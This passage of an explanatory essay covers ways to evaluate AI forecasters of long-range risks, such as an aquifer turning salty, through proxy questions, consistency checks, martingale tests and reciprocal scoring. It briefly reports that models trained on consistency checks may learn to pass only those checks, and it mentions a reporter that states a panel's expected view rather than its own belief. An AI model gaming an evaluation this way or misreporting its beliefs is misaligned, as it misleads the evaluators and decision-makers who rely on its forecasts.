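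The last column measures how much discrimination the early answer adds. It is the average squared change in the long-run probability, weighted by the probability of each answer. If the system's probabilities are right, its 10% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and learning the answer to the first question would reduce this by 0.0159, to 0.074.

Forecasting benchmarks are full of questions like the one about the water table because they resolve quickly and could go either way, but the minister would learn almost nothing from the answer. Finding salt in a farm's well would be far more alarming than finding it at the halfway marker, but it is so unlikely within two years that the question about the well is worth only about a fifth as much as the one about the marker. A good proxy question has a reasonable chance of producing an answer that would change the long-run forecast.

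In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find short-term questions whose answers would change forecasts of a distant outcome. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about early events that would change their minds about the risk from AI, and arranged the answers in "conditional trees". A tree starts from the distant outcome, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and branches according to whether each earlier event happens. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk if the answer to each question were yes and if it were no. By their estimates, the questions from the trees that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

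This suggests that popular questions are a poor way to learn about distant risks. But the measure depends entirely on eight people's opinions of how the early events bear on extinction. If those opinions are wrong, the questions selected using the trees will be the ones most likely to change people's minds for no good reason.

### The link to the later outcome

A good record on proxy questions doesn't test these opinions. Suppose two AI systems agree about the chance that salt will pass the marker and about the 20-year risk, but disagree about how the two are related:

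| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Salt passes the marker within two years | 15% | 15% |
| Wells ruined within 20 years | 10% | 10% |
| Wells ruined, if salt passes the marker | 40% | 16% |
| Wells ruined, if it doesn't | 4.7% | 8.9% |

Both sets of probabilities are consistent. B treats the marker as a weaker sign, with a 24% chance that salt passes it if the wells will be ruined and a 14% chance if they won't. The systems will get the same score in two years, and they would still be tied after a thousand such questions about other aquifers. But if salt passes the marker, A will estimate the risk at 40% and B at 16%. The minister may well stop the pumping if he relies on A and continue it if he relies on B.

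Testing which system is right requires aquifers where both the early salt measurements and the long-run outcome are known. Regions that have pumped heavily for 20 years could provide these if they recorded where the salt was early on. The minister would then be assuming, as the surrogate index requires, that the past relation between the two still holds in a new place under a new policy.

He could also weaken the relation himself by acting on it. If officials know that salt at the marker will end the programme, they might move the pumps away from the marker instead of away from the sea. The water at the marker would then stay fresh, and the forecast that it would stay fresh would be correct.

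Questions about intermediate dates can check part of the link sooner. With enough aquifers, an evaluator could see by year 5 whether those where salt passed the marker in year 2 were doing worse than the others, and compare the gap with what each system had predicted. This would reveal errors in either system's predictions for the first few years. Both systems could still be wrong about the remaining 15, when the salt may reach rock that lets water through faster, or farmers may have drilled new wells.

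## Checks that need no outcome

Even the question about salt at the halfway marker takes two years to resolve. An evaluator can run other checks today because they compare a system's forecasts with one another, or with other people's forecasts, rather than with events. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance that salt will ruin the wells by the end of 2050. Asked separately for the chance that salt won't ruin them by then, it gives 50%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong.

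### Contradictions and their price

A consistency check tests whether a forecaster's probabilities for related questions obey the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten of them. These four give the idea:

| Check | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 30% that salt ruins the wells by 2050, 50% that it doesn't |
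| Consequence | An event can't be more likely than something it implies | 12% that salt ruins the wells by 2040, 10% by 2050 |
| Conjunction | Two events together can't be more likely than either alone | 20% for ruined wells, 25% for ruined wells and a drought |
| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 50% for a drought, 40% for ruined wells if it comes, 30% for both |

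The size of a contradiction matters too, since a model may answer the same question with 48% one time and 50% the next. Paleka and colleagues measure it by how much a trader could win from it. If the system sold contracts at its own probabilities, each paying a dollar if the event happened, a trader could buy "ruined" for 30 cents and "not ruined" for 50, collect a dollar either way, and make 20 cents. But at fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so the winnings from any contradiction would be unlimited.

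They therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. (A negative figure is a loss.) The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For the 2050 question, the best prices are 39.6% and 60.4%:

| Contract | System's price | Trader's price | Gain if salt ruins the wells | Gain if it doesn't |
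|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined by 2050 | 30% | 39.6% | +0.277 | −0.147 |
| Not ruined by 2050 | 50% | 60.4% | −0.234 | +0.190 |
| Total | | | +0.043 | +0.043 |

The trader makes 4.3 cents whatever happens. There is a formula for this profit. Let a and b be the two probabilities that the system has implied for the same event, here 30% directly and 50% by subtraction:

profit = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

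The formula also applies to the conditional check. In the drought example, multiplying the probabilities gives 20%, while the direct forecast is 30%, which yields a profit of 0.013. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit reaches 0.01, roughly what a trader could win from someone who gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

The same gap gives the trader a larger profit when one of the probabilities is near zero. If a system gives 1% to ruin and 89% to escape, the total is also ten points short of 100%, but the trader's profit is 0.057, almost six times as much. The first figure implies a 1% risk of ruin and the second implies 11%, and a minister would treat those risks very differently.

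### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that software had written from news articles, all of which had resolved between May and August of that year. For each check, the researchers correlated the forecasters' average violation with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

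They also wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and turned them into 3,000 checks. They ran only GPT-4o on these. The last column gives the share of checks that it failed:

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions | Failed by GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
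|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 49% |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | 37% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Two conditionals in a chain | 0.78 | 0.75 | 65% |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional check did best overall. Error rates on the exam benchmark MMLU correlated with the same Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. Similarly, the nuclear experts whose 25-year risk estimates came closest to the compounding formula were also the most accurate.

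But eight models used in two ways make only 16 forecasters, and with 16 a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant. The results also depend heavily on the check, and the correlation for the negation check had the wrong sign on the news questions. This may be partly because negation is easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation. It fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25% rather than 50%, and it fails the chained version for the same reason.

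The correlations come from questions that resolved within months, and they rank forecasters by accuracy without measuring calibration. The 2028 questions could show whether consistency predicts accuracy about three years ahead, but only if enough systems answered them early. Chandak and colleagues have added one such system, OpenForecaster, and report that training on resolved questions made its long-range forecasts much more consistent.

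### Making forecasts consistent

More recent systems still give inconsistent probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a news search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events that each imply the next. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

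*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had reported that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested questions reliably. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, distinguish between asking related questions in separate chats and asking them all in one. Using one chat makes the test easier because a model can subtract its first answer from 100%, so an evaluator should use separate chats.

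Yuan and colleagues then tried several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Contradictions removed, opposites and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A language model without special training revises the forecasts | +4.0% | 100% |
| A formula moves them to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 answers ten times and the answers are averaged | −6.6% | 42% |
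| A language model trained on outcomes and consistency revises them | −9.3% | 86% |

Two of these methods removed every measured contradiction, but one made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten answers left more than half of the contradictions but improved accuracy more than either of those methods. The most accurate method was trained partly on resolved outcomes, which don't exist yet for forecasts about 2050.

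Making forecasts consistent can lower their total error and still make one of them less accurate. Suppose the evaluator changes the 30% and 50% from the 2050 example to 40% and 60%. If the wells stay fresh, the squared errors change from 0.09 and 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.16. If salt ruins them, the errors change from 0.49 and 0.25 to 0.36 and 0.36. The total falls by 0.02 in both cases, but one forecast gets worse each time, and it may be the one the minister asked for.

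Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that traded against its own contradictions and adopted the resulting prices. It became more consistent on the checks they used to correct it, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. They warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to do well only on that measure.

### What a contradiction proves about calibration

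A contradiction shows that a system isn't making full use of what it knows, but the system may still be calibrated. Suppose it gives half of a country's aquifers a 10% risk of ruin and the other half 50%, and both figures are right, so 30% of all the aquifers are ruined. Asked in separate chats whether each aquifer will escape ruin, the system ignores the differences and always answers 70%. Those answers are also calibrated, since 70% of the aquifers do escape, even though the two probabilities for each aquifer add up to 80% or 120% instead of 100%.

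Contradictions are more serious when they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose a system's forecasts of ruin and of escape for each aquifer add up to 80% on average. The actual frequencies must add up to 100%, so at least one of the two average forecasts must be wrong by ten points or more. An evaluator who asks about enough aquifers and averages the sums can therefore prove today that a system is miscalibrated on questions about 2050.

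No check of this kind can prove that a system is calibrated. The saltwater forecaster described earlier derives all its forecasts from the same yearly risk, so it could pass all ten checks even though its 20-year forecast was far too low.

This kind of consistency is also becoming easier to achieve. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. A system with a calculator can derive many consistent forecasts from one bad estimate.

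### Forecasts that drift predictably

The laws of probability also connect forecasts of the same event at different times. If a system says 10% now but can already foresee that it will say 15% next year, it should say 15% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster may hold later, given what it knows today:

expected later probability = present probability

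Mathematicians call this the martingale property. To test it, an evaluator could ask a system in 2026 about the risk to several hundred aquifers by 2050, ask again in 2027 with a year of new measurements, and fit a line:

change in forecast = a + b × first forecast

Both a and b should be close to zero. Suppose the aquifers that started at 10% average 13% a year later, and those that started at 40% average 37%. The slope b is then −6/30, or −0.2. The system's first forecasts were probably too extreme, and the evaluator knows this 23 years before the questions resolve. (The system might instead have lost information that it had in 2026, which would also be a fault.)

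*Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models' reasoning and uses the slope as its score. A positive slope would mean that reasoning tends to push a model further towards what it already believed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same property to a series of answers that a model generates itself. The model receives no new information between answers, so its belief shouldn't shift systematically.

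Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket would fail such a test. A month before questions resolve, they are too close to 50%, so on average they must move away from it during that month.

When a question has a deadline, the evaluator has to keep cases in the sample after the event has happened. Suppose a well has a 10% risk of turning salty over 20 years, spread evenly. If it is still fresh after a year, the forecast should fall to about 9.5%. About one well in 190 will have turned salty by then and moved to 100%. The average forecast is still 10% with those wells included, but leaving them out would make the forecasts appear to decline predictably. The evaluator must also keep using the same model, or the changes will partly reflect the switch to a new one.

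The squared changes in a forecast for a single question should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 10%, the limit is 0.09. A system that moves from 5% to 15% or back each year adds 0.01 each time and reaches the limit in nine years, so it is probably reacting to noise.

A forecaster can pass all of these tests by never changing its forecasts, since a forecast that stays at 10% doesn't drift. The saltwater forecaster would pass for ten years. Then, as the salt approached, its forecast for every remaining well would jump from about 5% to 40%. The jump would come ten years before the deadline, but ten years after the minister had to decide. A single jump shared by all the wells could also be bad luck rather than poor calibration.

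One version of the test needs no waiting. The evaluator asks what the system would forecast after each possible piece of news and checks that the average of those forecasts equals its present forecast. System A and System B in the previous section would both pass, although their forecasts differ on how much salt at the marker would raise the risk.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Consistency checks compare a forecaster only with itself. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing forecasters with each other when no outcome is available. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

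It isn't obvious why this should reward accuracy instead of conformity. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if everyone knows that one person always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, the others can win only by doing it too.

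The paper also gives a more general argument. Each forecaster cares to some degree (α) about being right and to some degree (π) about matching the others, and so reports

(α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

If everybody's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others' average is also their own best estimate of the truth, so they report that number. But if everybody has read the same mistaken textbook, both estimates shift by the same amount, and the forecasters still agree and receive their prizes despite the error.

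Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other group won't find. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

When used on an AI system, reciprocal scoring could reward the wrong reporter from the earlier example, which predicts what a panel of hydrologists would say instead of stating what the system believes.

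Related methods also score people against their peers. In Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answers and predict everyone else's, and answers that are more common than predicted score higher. Proxy scoring rules use an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, but compare the forecast with a stand-in for the outcome. ForecastBench uses the current crowd forecast as the stand-in.

### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

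Karger and colleagues first tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups with different rules for winning one of five $100 prizes. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

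| Group | Who won the prizes | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Winners of a random draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Those closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the outcomes | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both did significantly better than the random draw. This is good evidence that people work just as carefully when a panel's forecasts decide the prize.

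It is weaker evidence about 2050, because the participants were trying to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict real outcomes, which arrived within a month. Neither group would have that incentive on a question that resolves in 2050.

The study didn't test calibration either. Its second measure covered the whole range of values that people thought possible, and reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on it than ordinary scoring. But this measure added up the squared distances between five percentiles of each forecast and the outcome, which rewards false certainty. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who gave percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets an error of 1,125, while someone who answered 80 for all five gets 125.

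In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19. They also predicted deaths under 11 policies and two packages of policies, assuming that the government imposed each one immediately. That wording matters for a minister because people asked what would happen "if there is a mask mandate" may expect more deaths with one, since governments impose mandates when epidemics are bad. The difference between a policy forecast and the original forecast is an estimate of the policy's effect, which ordinary scoring could never check.

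The teams largely agreed on how the policies ranked by lives saved, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for the smaller set of 2021 policies. Together they estimated that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

Their forecasts of total deaths, however, were far too low:

| Year | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
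| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

Two totals from one epidemic can't establish that the forecasters were miscalibrated, and the 2020 figure was close to their 75th percentile. But strong agreement about policies clearly didn't guarantee good forecasts of the epidemic itself. The evidence on the policies is mixed. Later studies also found that banning large gatherings had little effect, but they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. (The studies often covered looser orders than the one in the tournament.)

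Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from what they believed, by about 15% on average.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger et al.) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range risks. This method can give forecasters a reason to work hard on a question before its outcome is known, but it doesn't show whether their shared answer is calibrated.

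### Errors that language models share

Agreement among forecasters is good evidence only if they would make different mistakes. AI systems learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster. The correlation overstates how similar the models are, because he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If 40% of events happen, and two forecasters guess at random and independently with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.24 to both errors and each forecaster's guessing adds 0.04. Their errors then have a correlation of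 0.24/0.28, or 0.86, even though their guesses are unrelated.

Spiro's figures for bias are more convincing. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would still have given an overestimate of 11 points. These are older models, and their training data probably included some of the answers, but that should have reduced their errors.

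Other studies have found shared errors in tasks with known answers:

- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the true answer. Models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than others.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.
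- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were both wrong, as did models with shared characteristics.

By the formula for correlated outcomes given earlier, 15 models with an error correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones (15/10.1). Similar training text may not be the only cause of this correlation, since misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key would also make models err together. These findings come from legal questions and rough estimates, and may not hold for long-range forecasts. But if more accurate forecasting models also share more errors, agreement between models will become less informative as AI systems improve.

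The minister would learn more by comparing the AI system with a forecaster likely to make different mistakes, such as a physical model of the aquifer. If the two give average risks of 10% and 30% for the same large set of aquifers, they can't both be calibrated. If both give 10%, they may still omit the same factor, such as illegal wells.

### Why failing a check counts for more than passing

Failing these checks is stronger evidence about a system's calibration than passing them, because a badly calibrated system can pass easily, while a well-calibrated one should rarely fail badly. Suppose half of the available AI systems are well calibrated for 2050, and that 95% of these pass a set of checks, as do 60% of the badly calibrated ones. A system that passes then has a 61% chance of being well calibrated, up from 50%, and one that fails has an 11% chance. The percentages are invented, but the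 imbalance will appear whenever most badly calibrated systems can pass.

Training systems on the checks would make the checks less useful. If 90% of the badly calibrated systems learned to pass, passing would raise the chance that a system is well calibrated only from 50% to 51%, and failing would lower it to 33%. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any such benchmark secret so that developers can't train on it. The minister could then still reject bad systems, but wouldn't know whether a system that passes is right about 2050.
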